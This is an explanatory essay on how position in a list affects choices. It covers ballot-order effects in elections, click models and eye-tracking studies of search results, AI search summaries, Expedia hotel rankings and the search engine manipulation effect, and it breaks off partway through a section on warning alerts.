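A few satisficers, voters who choose the first acceptable candidate on the ballot, are enough to produce a noticeable order effect. Suppose five candidates are running for one seat, and each has an independent one-half chance of being acceptable to any given voter. One voter in ten satisfices, picking at random if nobody is acceptable. The other voters divide evenly, which gives each candidate 18% of the total vote. The satisficers' votes bring the first-listed candidate to about 23.1% and the last to about 18.4%.

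If a satisficer reads down a list of five candidates, and each is independently acceptable to her with probability 1/2, she chooses the first with probability 1/2. She chooses the second with probability 1/4, because the first must be unacceptable and the second acceptable, and so on down the list. With probability 1/32 she finds none of them acceptable and picks at random, which adds 1/160 to each candidate's chances.

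| Place | Share of satisficers | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 20.6% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 18.4% |

Without satisficers, each candidate would get 20%. The first candidate's gain of about three points is within the range that researchers have found in American primaries, even though 90% of the voters in the example ignore the order.

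The first candidate's gain depends on how demanding the satisficers are. If each candidate had a one-fifth chance of being acceptable, the first would get 20.7% of the vote, and if the chance were nine-tenths, he would get 27.0%. A small group of undemanding voters can therefore raise the first candidate's share as much as a larger group of fussier ones. Telling the two groups apart requires looking at how quickly the advantage fades down the list. In the table, the gap between neighbouring places halves with each step, because half the satisficers who reach a candidate find him unacceptable and carry on.

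### Testing the model with several seats

Most ballot studies cannot separate satisficing from other explanations, because nearly all the explanations predict that the first name will do best when each voter has one vote. Meredith and Salant saw that elections for California's city councils and school boards allow a better test, since voters can cast as many votes as there are seats to fill, often two or three.

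In a two-seat race, a satisficer has used at most one vote when she reaches the second name, so she can still vote for that candidate if he is acceptable. The first two candidates should therefore do equally well. The third may miss out because she may already have used both votes. If each candidate has a one-half chance of being acceptable, as in the example, satisficers would vote for the five candidates 50%, 50%, 37.5%, 25% and 15.6% of the time, in ballot order.

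In a race for K seats, then, the first drop should come between place K and place K+1. The gap between the candidates listed second and third should therefore be larger in two-seat races, where some voters have used both votes before they reach the third name, than in three-seat races, where every voter still has at least one vote left.

Meredith and Salant found neither pattern. In 3,402 races with at least two winners and two losers, candidates listed first won 52.3% of the time and those listed second won 45.4%. This gap of 6.9 percentage points (standard error 1.3) should have been zero. The gap between candidates listed second and third should have been larger in two-seat races than in three-seat races, but it was 2.7 points smaller. This second result is weaker evidence because its standard error is also 2.7 points, so a modest difference in the predicted direction remains possible.

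The predictions could fail if voters don't realise that they have several votes. Meredith and Salant looked at the ballots of 1,313 people in a 2006 school board election in Fullerton, where each voter had three votes. About 46% skipped the race. Of the rest, 66% used all three votes and 25% used only one. Even some of those single votes were probably deliberate, since nearly half went to the only candidate who was not an incumbent. A voter who wants one candidate to win can leave the other votes unused to avoid helping that candidate's rivals.

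Meredith and Salant also calculated that if every voter satisficed with a single vote, the gap between the first and second ballot positions would be the square of the probability that a candidate is acceptable. A gap of 6.9 points implies a probability of about 0.26. The gap between the second and third positions should then be 74% as large, or about five points, but it was only 1.4.

This calculation assumes that everyone satisfices, so it is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks. If 11% of voters satisficed, each casting a single vote and finding four in five candidates acceptable, the same formulas would give gaps of about 7 points between first and second place and 1.4 points between second and third. Such voters might therefore explain the results for the top three places, but not why candidates in last place did slightly better than those in the middle.

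In races with five to nine candidates, Meredith and Salant found that being listed first gained candidates 2.5 points near the bottom of the range of vote shares and 4.4 points near the top. Satisficing predicts such a difference, because a stronger candidate is acceptable to more of the voters who start with his name. Some voters may just pick the first name without considering anyone, but that would help weak and strong candidates equally.

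Attention may explain the advantage of the first and last positions better than a fixed standard of acceptability does. People may think harder about the first names, or decide which names to consider before knowing anything about them. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal with time to read only three of seven arbitrarily numbered papers. Among the students, 79% chose to read the first paper, 14% the fifth and 34% the last. The most common selections were the first three papers (39%) and the first, middle and last (19%). The students could not have been satisficing, since they had learned nothing about any paper's quality. An excellent paper in fifth place would have had little chance of publication, because few students would have read it.

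### Ties and official approval

A voter might also read the whole ballot, find two candidates equally good and use the order to break the tie. This could explain why the candidate listed first does better than the one listed second even when voters have two votes. A voter who firmly supports the fourth candidate but has no preference for the other vote would give it to the first name rather than the second.

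If voters use ballot order mainly to break ties, it should matter less when they have another way to decide. California's local ballots show each candidate's occupation, and nearly all incumbents use this line to say they hold the office. Yet Meredith and Salant estimated that being listed first helped candidates 1.3 points more when every incumbent was running than when at least one was not, though this difference could be due to chance. Incumbents also gained more from being listed first than other candidates did. These results suggest that tie-breaking is not the main cause of the order effect, although a voter could still be undecided between two incumbents or two newcomers.

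Voters may also take first place as a sign of official approval. This would have been understandable in California before 1975, when incumbents usually came first. Such a belief should help only the top name, and the effect should disappear if voters know that chance decided the order. California now orders candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet, and it holds the drawing in public and notifies the media beforehand, but first place still helps. That counts against the endorsement theory only if voters know about the drawing, and neither Ho and Imai nor Meredith and Salant surveyed voters to find out.

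### When order carries information

Voters may also use a candidate's place as a clue to something they want to know. This is reasonable when the clue is usually right, as it may be when a search engine puts its best results first. Rubinstein and Salant allow for this with a model in which a person ranks combinations of an option and a place, so the same option can seem better in one place than in another. Unlike satisficing, this explanation can account for an advantage at any place on the list, depending on what people think the order means.

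North Carolina's judicial elections show how ballot order can mislead voters. For years, the state's ballots listed the parties of presidential candidates but not of judicial candidates. In *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025) investigated whether voters used the order of the parties in the presidential race to guess the judicial candidates' parties. If the Democrat is listed first for president, a Democratic voter might assume that the first judicial candidate is also a Democrat.

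In 2016 Donald Trump appeared above Hillary Clinton on North Carolina's ballot because state law put the governor's party first. In a race for the state Supreme Court, which had no party labels, a random drawing put the Democratic challenger, Michael Morgan, above the Republican incumbent, Robert Edmunds. Morgan carried 52 of the 76 counties that Trump won. Five Court of Appeals races on the same ballot did have party labels, and in each the Republican carried at least 87% of Trump's counties.

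Morgan might have had the usual advantage of being listed first, or might have benefited for reasons unrelated to the ballot. Arlotto and colleagues therefore compared 13 statewide judicial races without party labels, held between 2004 and 2016. The party order was the reverse of that in the presidential race in six of them and the same in seven. The researchers adjusted for each candidate's ballot position, incumbency and many other factors.

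Most of the mistakes cancel out in the results. When the order is reversed in an evenly divided precinct, the Democratic judge loses some Democratic votes but gains a similar number from confused Republicans, for an estimated net loss of only about one percentage point. In a precinct where everyone voted for the Democratic presidential candidate, no Republicans would make the opposite mistake, so the judge's whole loss would consist of miscast Democratic votes. Arlotto and colleagues extended their estimates to such one-party precincts and concluded that, among people who vote by party even when the ballot shows no labels, a reversed order led 12.0% of Democrats and 15.4% of Republicans to vote for the wrong judge.

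The standard errors are 3.6 and 4.0 points, and the figures depend on the method. A simpler analysis put the share at 16.0% for Democrats and 4.2% for Republicans, with the Republican share indistinguishable from zero. The data include 37,690 precinct results, but the order varied only between the 13 races, so there is less independent evidence than that number suggests. Later races support the explanation, since reversing the order had no such effect in 17 judicial contests from 2016 to 2024 that did have party labels.

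Neither satisficing nor costly search can explain why the result depended on the order of the presidential candidates, because both predict an advantage for the first-listed judge regardless of that order. The North Carolina voters may have been trying to vote carefully but using a misleading clue to guess the judges' parties. They would not have to guess if the ballot printed party labels.

### When campaigns react to the order

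Candidates often learn their place on the ballot weeks before an election and can change their campaigns in response, but all these explanations assume that order affects people while they are voting. In *How Campaigns Respond to Ballot Position*, Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz (2020) studied Colombia's 2015 council elections. On 4 August, 1,099 municipalities each held a lottery for the order of the party lists, and the election followed on 25 October.

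Lists in the top row won 0.9 percentage points more of the vote than other lists, which averaged 12.6%. Top-row lists also raised about 12.5% more money and spent about 12.3% more. The difference in spending appeared mainly in the last weeks of the campaign, and top-row lists had not spent significantly more before the lottery. The extra money came mostly from the candidates themselves, so little of it can have come from donors backing a likely winner.

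Candidates seem to have responded to their chances of winning a seat. Some Colombian lists are open, so voters can choose a person on the list, while on closed lists the party decides who gets its seats. Spending rose only on open lists, where candidates can win votes for themselves. Even there, only candidates further down the list spent more, and the person at the head, who was often well known and likely to win anyway, did not.

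The effect of this spending on votes is less clear. Among lists below the top row, every extra 1,000 pesos spent per registered voter was associated with a vote share 3.1 points higher. Top-row lists spent about 82 pesos more per voter, which at that rate would add 0.25 points, or more than a quarter of their total advantage. Gulzar and colleagues call this estimate speculative. Popular parties may find it easier to raise money, in which case the spending would not have caused all the extra votes.

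Campaigns could also do the opposite and relax after a lucky draw, in which case studies of election results would understate the direct effect of order on voters. Gulzar and colleagues found that campaigns had time to respond in nine of the twelve earlier natural experiments they reviewed. Ho and Imai considered such reactions unlikely in California's statewide elections because the lottery takes place very late. Ballot order also rotates in those elections, so no candidate is first everywhere. California's local elections have no rotation, which gives a candidate who draws first place more reason to spend money in response.

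## Attention to the top of a page of search results

Search engines log every click, and researchers can record where people look before they click. This lets them study looking at an item (examination) separately from choosing it. Ballot studies have to treat these two steps as one, because a marked ballot does not show which names the voter read.

An item's click-through rate is the share of its appearances that lead to a click. *User browsing models*, a paper from Google's research group, treats this rate as the probability that a user examines the item multiplied by the probability that they click after examining it. If half of all searchers look at a result and 30% of those click, the click-through rate is 15%. The rate would also be 15% if everyone looked and 15% clicked, so a low rate alone cannot show whether people missed a result or rejected it.

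### Eye-tracking studies

For *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (2004), Granka, Joachims and Gay recruited 36 American students and gave each ten questions to answer with Google. Half the questions required finding a particular homepage, and the rest required finding a fact. An eye-tracker recorded the students' fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds during which people take in most of what they see. The researchers got complete recordings from 26 students, covering 397 searches.

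Students took 7.78 seconds on average to choose a link. They looked at the first and second results for almost the same amount of time, but clicked on the first far more often. Looking time dropped sharply after the second result and was roughly level from the sixth to the tenth. It probably leveled off because students could usually see only the first five or six results without scrolling, and those who scrolled saw the rest together. Only one student clicked on the seventh result, which was often just below the edge of the screen.

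Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, gave a fuller account, probably of the same sessions, since the participant details match. Students generally read from the top down. Before clicking on the third link, they had looked at the second in 82.6% of cases and at the first in 73.9%. The true figures may be slightly higher, because the tracker sometimes missed a glance. Students also looked at links below the one they chose. They had looked at the second result before 56.8% of their clicks on the first.

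In a second phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of Google's results. They recruited 22 students and got usable recordings from 16. Six of those 16 saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected anything. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of results pages on which students clicked each of the top two links.

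| Result | Google's order (85 pages) | Top two swapped (114 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first choice | 42% (in first place) | 12% (in second place) |
| Google's second choice | 8% (in second place) | 34% (in first place) |

Whichever result was on top got far more clicks. The size of the effect is uncertain because only eleven students produced these pages, and they wrote their own queries. In the first phase, people looked at the first two results almost equally. If they did so here too, differences in viewing cannot explain much of the gap in clicks. Joachims and colleagues attributed the gap to trust in the ranker, meaning that people treat a high position as evidence of quality.

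When the results appeared in reverse order, with the one Google ranked tenth at the top, students examined more results and clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80. The average position of a clicked link moved from 2.66 to 4.03. These changes show that the quality of the results still affected what students clicked.

### Two models of clicking

Click models are formulas that predict clicks from the order of the results and the appeal of each one, where appeal is the probability that someone who examines a result clicks on it. In the position-based model, each place k has a fixed examination rate x(k), whatever the results are. The probability of a click on a result with appeal a is

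x(k) × a

In the cascade model, the user starts at the top and decides about each result in turn. She moves on if she does not click, and stops for good if she does. To click on the result in place k, she must therefore have passed over everything above it. If the results have appeals a₁, a₂ and so on from the top, the probability is

(1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₖ₋₁) × aₖ

Suppose a search returns three results, A, B and C, in that order, with appeals of 60%, 30% and 50%. Suppose also, for the position-based model, that everyone examines the first place, 70% of people examine the second and 50% the third. That model predicts clicks on B in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of searches. In the cascade model, only the 40% of users who don't click A go on to examine B, so B receives clicks in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of searches. The table also shows the results when A and C trade places.

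| Result | Position-based, order ABC | Position-based, order CBA | Cascade, order ABC | Cascade, order CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 60% | 21% |
| B | 21% | 21% | 12% | 15% |
| C | 25% | 50% | 14% | 50% |

B stays in second place. Its predicted rate does not change in the position-based model, but it rises from 12% to 15% in the cascade model because fewer people stop at C than at A. Users in the cascade model are in effect satisficers, who stop at the first result that is good enough.

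In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008) tested which account fits real searches by changing the order of results on a major search engine. Simple position models fitted the clicks poorly, including one in which attention declines down the page and one in which some users click on the first result whatever it is. The cascade model best explained clicks on the top results.

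The main fault of the position-based model is that it ignores the other results on the page. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives an example from British searches for "myspace", then a popular social network. The search engine normally put the British site, uk.myspace.com, first. When the main site, www.myspace.com, was first, its click-through rate was 97%. When it was second, below the British site, the rate was 11%. Across all searches, a page got only about twice as many clicks in first place as in second, so a model with one fixed effect for each place predicted a rate of 21% for the main site in first place. Most people who searched for "myspace" had found what they wanted before they reached the second result, so an examination rate for second place that fits them would be too low for people comparing insurance policies.

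The cascade model, by contrast, is too strict. It allows only one click per search and assumes that nobody gives up halfway down the page. It also conflicts with the eye-tracking results, since over half of the clicks on the first result came after the user had looked at the second.

Chapelle and Zhang's own model relaxes these rules by separating the appeal of a link from the quality of the page behind it. A user who clicks may be disappointed and return to the results. Any user who is not yet satisfied looks at the next result with a fixed probability, and a value of 0.9 fitted the data best. In the example, suppose A satisfies half the people who click on it. Then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of users are satisfied and stop there, and 0.9 × 70% = 63% go on to examine B. The chance of a click on B is 0.63 × 0.3, or about 19%, which is between the predictions of the two simpler models.

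Chapelle and Zhang compared the models on 58 million search sessions. For each page, they withheld the sessions in which it ranked first and used the others to predict its click-through rate in first place. Their model was the most accurate, and it predicted a rate of 95% for the main Myspace site. The strict cascade model also did better than the position-based model, although it could use only sessions with exactly one click. Descendants of these models are still in use. *CLAX* (2025), for example, describes software that can fit them to billions of query-document pairs on a single graphics processor.

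A model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about which results people examine. Suppose people who skip the first result for "jaguar" often click on the second. A cascade model would attribute this to their reading further down the page, but they may also have wanted the animal when the first result was about the car. *User browsing models* reports that, for advertisements on search pages, differences in what people wanted explained a substantial part of the variation that earlier research had attributed entirely to examination.

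### Estimating examination by moving results

Search companies cannot track every user's eyes, so they use clicks to estimate which results people look at. Click-through rates by position are a poor guide because search engines put their best results first. Chapelle and Zhang found that these rates fall faster down the page than attention does. Shuffling every page at random would solve the problem, but users would get bad results.

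A gentler method, which Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) describe in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, is to swap the first result with the one in a randomly chosen place k. Chance decides which top results move, so those that move and those that stay have the same average appeal, a. The appeal then cancels out when one click-through rate is divided by the other:

rate in place k / rate in first place = (x(k) × a) / (x(1) × a) = x(k) / x(1)

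If results that originally ranked first get clicks 40% of the time in first place and 10% of the time in fifth, then users examine fifth place 0.25 times as often as first. The method gives only these ratios, which equal absolute rates if everyone examines the first result.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel ran such swaps for seven days on the top 21 places of a search engine for scientific articles. The lowest relative rate was about 0.12. However, they smoothed their noisy estimates by mixing in the raw click-through rate of each place, so the estimates may still reflect some of the difference in merit between high and low results.

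Engineers use these rates to learn from clicks without simply reinforcing the existing order. They divide each click by the examination rate of its position, so a click at a position with a rate of 0.12 counts as about eight clicks at the top. In a live comparison on the same search engine, a ranking trained this way did significantly better than the one the engine's operators had built by hand.

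The word "examination" can be misleading here, because the swap measures every reason why clicks fall at lower positions, including trust in the ranker. In the student experiment, clicks on Google's first choice dropped from 42% to 12% when it moved to second place, which would imply a relative examination rate of 0.29. But eye-tracking showed that students looked at the two places almost equally often.

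The method also depends on the position-based model being correct. If people behave as in the cascade model, a swap changes how many get past the first place, so no place has a single rate. In the example with three results, moving A from first place to third cuts its clicks from 60% to 21%, a ratio of 0.35, while the same move cuts C's from 50% to 14%, a ratio of 0.28. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2020) therefore derived separate formulas for users who read this way, and showed in experiments that the formulas worked for one cascade-type model.

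Randomly swapping results to measure the effect of position makes the results worse for users, especially when the best result moves far down. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, avoided this by using differences between ranking programs that a company was already running. If one program puts a document second and another puts it fifth, and chance decides which program handles a search, this has the same effect as a random swap. The method fails if the programs receive different kinds of searches.

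The first test of the method used arXiv's full-text search, with three ranking programs and about 53,000 searches, half of which were set aside for deliberate swaps. All three programs put a document in the same place only 7.39% of the time, so there were plenty of natural swaps. The estimates from these were close to those from deliberate swaps and more precise. In a second test, on searches of people's own files in Google Drive, the method's estimates were again close to those from deliberate swaps, while raw click-through rates were far off.

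### AI summaries above the results

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results on many search pages. The Pew Research Center analysed 900 American adults' browsing from March 2025, which included 68,879 searches, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. That month, 58% of the adults made at least one search that produced a summary. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one.

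*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found fewer clicks, and more people ending their browsing sessions, on pages with summaries. It analysed one month of browsing by 900 Americans, apparently the same group, so it is not independent confirmation. Google disputes the implication for publishers, arguing that the summaries create new opportunities for people to connect with websites (Muscat, 2025, *STUDY: Fewer clicks on links with an AI summary*).

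The gap between 8% and 15% does not measure the effect of the summaries, because Google decides which searches get one. It may show summaries mainly for simple questions, for which people would have clicked less anyway. Agarwal (not the Agarwal of the ranking experiments) and Sen avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment with 1,000 users for two weeks, described in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, and users were no more satisfied.

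Pew's figures amount to a relative fall of 47%. The smaller fall in the experiment would be expected if some of Pew's gap came from differences in the kinds of search people made, though the two studies did not measure exactly the same thing. The experiment leaves little doubt that the summaries themselves reduce clicks substantially.

AI Overviews may benefit some sites. Reddit, a discussion site, often ranks below the top results but is among the sources that AI Overviews cite most, and earlier research found that the summaries increased engagement there. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* found no such benefit for Wikipedia, which already ranked near the top.

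Results that rank higher still have an advantage when an AI summary appears above them. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people in Melbourne as they completed ten search tasks on imitation Google pages, each with an AI Overview above ten ordinary results. Clicks declined with rank, and the correlation between the two was 0.94. The table shows how people divided their looking time, alongside figures the researchers took from an earlier study by Zhijing Wu and colleagues, in which some pages had only results and others had a short direct answer at the top.

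| Part of the page | Results only | Direct answer on top | AI Overview on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or overview | – | 50% | 59% |
| Result 1 | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Result 2 | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Result 3 | 16% | 5% | 4% |
| Result 4 | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| Result 5 | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Results 6–10 | 14% | 8% | 7% |

In one study, the first result received 31% of looking time on pages with only results. In another, it received 9% when it appeared below an AI Overview, about as much as the fourth or fifth result received on pages with only results. But people spent only about 31% of their time on the ten results when there was an overview, so the first result still received 29% of the time spent on results. The overview took attention from all the results, but what remained was divided among them in much the same way. The studies used different people, tasks and page designs, so the similarity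 between the 31% and 29% shares could be partly a coincidence.

These figures are shares of looking time, which may not match shares of clicks. Allawati and colleagues gave participants queries that other people had written for an earlier study, and removed the source links from the overviews, so participants could not refine a search or click through from an overview.

The experiment also does not show whether people read the overview because of its position or its content, since it was always at the top. Allawati and colleagues suspect that interest in the content mattered, because in an earlier eye-tracking study people gave more attention to the first ordinary result than to the advertisements above it. People also spent longer per word on the overview (170 milliseconds) than on the first result (99 milliseconds). Moving the overview down the page for a random half of users would show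 how much of this attention depends on its position.

### When experts read an arbitrary list

Favouring the top of a search page is reasonable when the search engine has put the best results there. The NBER's weekly email of new economics papers, described at the start, did not list papers in order of quality, and many of its readers were professional economists who could judge a title for themselves. Even so, being listed first raised a paper's views by 33%, downloads by 29% and citations by 27%.

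The similarity of these three figures suggests that first place works mainly by causing more people to notice a paper. If these extra readers are as interested as the others, views, downloads and citations should all rise by the same proportion, and they nearly did. Downloads per view were 1.29 / 1.33, or 97% of the usual level, and citations per view were 95%. Both ratios would have been much lower if first place had mostly attracted people who clicked idly and lost interest. This is only a rough check, since all three estimates are uncertain and many people who cite a paper find it in some other way.

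The advantage was also smaller than in search results, where a page got about twice as many clicks in first place as in second. One likely reason is that a searcher often needs a single answer and stops when she finds it, whereas an economist can skim twenty titles and open several papers. The cascade model, in which a reader works down the list and stops at the first interesting title, therefore fits the email poorly. It cannot explain why the last paper also gained views and downloads, because such a reader is least likely to reach that paper.

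## Whether a high rank changes what people believe

A high place on a list can lead more people to choose an option because they examine only the top few, or because they trust the ranker and think less of whatever is lower down. If trust is the reason, whoever sets the order can influence people's opinions as well as what they read.

Researchers cannot tell from click counts alone whether people choose a top result because they see it first or because they think it must be the best. Eye-tracking can help, since it shows whether people looked at a good result before passing it over. Researchers can also track what people do after they click. A traveller who opens a hotel's page only because she saw it first has no extra reason to book it, but one who thinks the top hotel must be the best may still prefer it after reading the details.

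### Secretly reversed results

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports further results, apparently from the experiment with swapped and reversed Google results described in the last section. Students' choices were still strongly biased towards the higher links, even when the text shown with those links was less relevant. If they had relied on their own judgment, students with a reversed page should have moved down to the best links. Students with altered pages examined them more closely but did worse than students with normal pages.

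Trust in the ranker would explain why the students read more closely but then made worse choices. Limited attention may also have contributed, because the best links were at the bottom and some students may have stopped before reaching them. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the page, but either trust or limited attention could explain that.

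In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016. Students shown reversed pages looked at the results for an average of 37.6 seconds per task, compared with 16.5 seconds for those shown normal pages. A result's position influenced where the students looked more than its relevance did, but relevance determined their clicks. That differs from the American result, though both studies were too small to show that trust had declined. The German students also rated each result's relevance after finishing the task, when they knew which link they had chosen. This could have made relevance look more important than it was.

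Engineers who estimate examination from clicks have to allow for trust too. In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues, whose earlier work on natural swaps appears in the last section, proposed a click model in which place affects a user's judgment of a result as well as the chance of looking at it. Let r be the probability that a result is relevant, and x(k) the examination rate of place k. A user who examines place k clicks on a relevant result with probability g(k) and on an irrelevant one with probability b(k). The probability of a click is then

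x(k) × [r × g(k) + (1 − r) × b(k)]

Suppose all users examine the first two places. In first place, they click on 90% of relevant results and 40% of irrelevant ones. In second place, they click on 70% of relevant results and 10% of irrelevant ones. A result with an even chance of being relevant then gets clicks 65% of the time in first place and 40% in second. The position-based model would put the examination rate of second place at 40/65, or 62%, although everyone looked at it. Trust helps bad results more than good ones in this example, because moving from second place to first raises the click rate by 30 percentage points for an irrelevant result and 20 for a relevant one.

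### Randomly ordered hotels

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some users hotels in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 searches, 31% of which had a random order. If users assumed that Expedia had sorted these lists as usual, their trust in its ranking could still have influenced them.

After adjusting for price, star rating and other features, Ursu found that people opened hotels in the top five positions 6.2 percentage points more often than hotels below the twentieth. Once people had opened a hotel's page, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 6.7% of clicks on randomly ordered hotels led to a booking, and the estimated difference between the top five positions and those below the twentieth was 0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.28. Hotels near the top got more bookings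 only because more people opened their pages.

In searches that used Expedia's own ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top were also more likely to be booked after a click, as one would expect if the ranking put better hotels first. A researcher with only those data might have concluded that a high rank improves people's opinion of a hotel.

The random lists are good evidence that a high place did not give people a lasting belief in a hotel's quality. But it could have raised their expectations just enough to make them open the hotel's page, where they then judged it by its photographs and reviews. To test this, Ursu used "opaque offers", advertisements for a discounted room in an unnamed hotel. Expedia usually reserved the fifth place on the list for one of these, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth place. That hotel was still fifth in Expedia's order, so people who treat rank as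 a sign of quality should have thought no less of it, but reaching it took slightly more effort.

People opened the fifth hotel 1.8 percentage points less often when an offer pushed it down the page, or 2.1 points after adjustments (standard error 1.0). Ursu concluded that rank works by changing the effort of searching, not people's expectations. That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The test suggests that effort matters when expectations stay the same, but a hotel that moved from fifth to sixth in the ranking might lose clicks for both reasons.

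The drop is also surprisingly large for a single place. In the same data, the chance of a click fell by only about 0.7 percentage points per place between the top five hotels and the next five. The advertisement may have distracted people or attracted clicks that the data do not record. Ursu thought this unlikely to explain the result, because the drop was at least as large among searches that included a click lower on the list. The standard error is large enough that the true effect could be 0.7 points.

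Ursu estimated the effort in dollars using a costly-search model, like the one Ho and Imai applied to voters. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average effect of one place at $1.92, when the average room cost about $160 a night. The dissertation's figure was $2.64, so the estimate depends somewhat on the details of the analysis. Both are far below the $35 that one earlier study reported without randomised lists. Ursu's estimates may be slightly too low, because Expedia released only searches with at least one click, which leaves out people who gave up without opening anything.

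Greminger (2021), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, used the same Expedia data and found that cheaper hotels and those with other attractive features gained most from a higher position. Limited attention easily explains this. If moving up doubles the share of people who see a hotel from 40% to 80%, a hotel that appeals to 10% of them gains four percentage points, while one that appeals to 2% gains less than one. Trust in the ranker could have produced the opposite pattern, as in the example with relevant and irrelevant results, by making weak hotels seem better than they were.

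A site paid by commission therefore has a reason to put good-value hotels first, even though expensive rooms earn it more per booking. In Greminger's simulations, a ranking designed to raise revenue made consumers 0.92% better off than a random one, compared with 0.98% for a ranking designed for their benefit. Studies of search advertising have found that the most popular advertisements gain least from a high position. Greminger suggests that people using a general search engine often know what they want and will look further down for it.

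### The search engine manipulation effect

Travellers can usually judge a hotel from the details on its page. Politicians are harder to judge, and each page a voter opens may be an argument for one side. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reported that biased search rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", based on five experiments with 4,556 participants.

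Three of the experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. The participants chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and knew almost nothing about either. In the fourth experiment, 2,100 people from all 50 American states made the same choice online. In the fifth, 2,150 undecided voters in India were asked during the 2014 general election about the three main candidates, whom they knew well.

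Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation search engine before choosing again. The search engine listed 30 real web pages, six per page of results. The researchers randomly assigned participants to rankings that favoured one candidate or the other, and in the four American experiments another group saw a neutral order. A ranking biased towards Gillard, for example, began with the pages most favourable to her and ended with those most favourable to Abbott. In most of the American experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page.

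When the researchers asked participants whether anything about the results had bothered them, 8.6% of those in the American online experiment and 0.5% of those in India complained of bias. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that such a vague question probably missed some people who had noticed the bias.

In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Epstein (2023) stressed that every participant had access to the same pages and that only their order differed. But participants didn't read all the pages. They spent most of their time on the first page of results, and the average search in the online experiment lasted about five minutes, so the ranking determined much of what they read. The experiments are therefore closer to giving people newspapers that support opposing sides than to giving everyone the same arguments in a different order.

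### What the 20% measures

Epstein and Robertson reported the effect as "vote manipulation power", the relative increase in the number of people who chose the candidate their ranking favoured. Of the 1,400 people who saw a biased ranking in the American online experiment, 701 chose the favoured candidate before searching and 961 did afterwards. The increase of 260 is 37.1% of the original 701, but support among all 1,400 rose by 18.6 percentage points.

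All four American experiments exceeded 20% on the relative measure. In India, the number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6%, or 3.6 percentage points. Epstein and Robertson raised the Indian figure to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, arguing that a search company could learn to recognise such people and show them something else. The calculation then includes 133 people who moved towards the candidate and nobody who moved away. Some people change their minds in any survey, so counting changes in only one direction would give a positive result even if the ranking had no effect.

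Epstein often cites shifts of up to 80% in some groups, a figure that comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, pointed out that researchers who test many small groups will find some extreme results by chance. She also objected that the measure adds the gains from rankings biased towards different candidates, although a real search engine would favour only one. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%. Zweig preferred to report the Indian result as a gain of between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate.

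The measure is defensible when only two candidates are running. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later study that uses it, notes that if a group starts evenly split, the measure equals the winning margin afterwards. If a candidate's support rises from 50% to 60%, the relative rise is 20%, and the candidate now leads by 60% to 40%, a 20-point margin that a campaign would want to know about. But only a net 10% of the group has changed sides, so Epstein and Robertson were wrong to describe the measure elsewhere in their paper as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed.

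Zweig also complained that the analysis did not use the neutral group as a baseline. In the American online experiment, biased rankings gained Gillard 24.6 points and Abbott 12.6, but people with the neutral ranking also moved 6.3 points towards Gillard, presumably because they liked what they read. Compared with them, a favourable ranking helped both candidates about equally, adding 18.3 points for Gillard and 18.9 for Abbott. Averaging over both candidates cancels the general movement towards Gillard, so the combined estimate is sound.

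### Alerts and the role of trust

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people, mostly Americans, using the 2015 British contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. One third of the participants saw no warning. Another third saw a banner naming the candidate the rankings favoured, and the last third saw both the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it supported. The table compares these results with the original experiments. The figures in points are calculated from the published counts as shares of everyone who saw a biased ranking.

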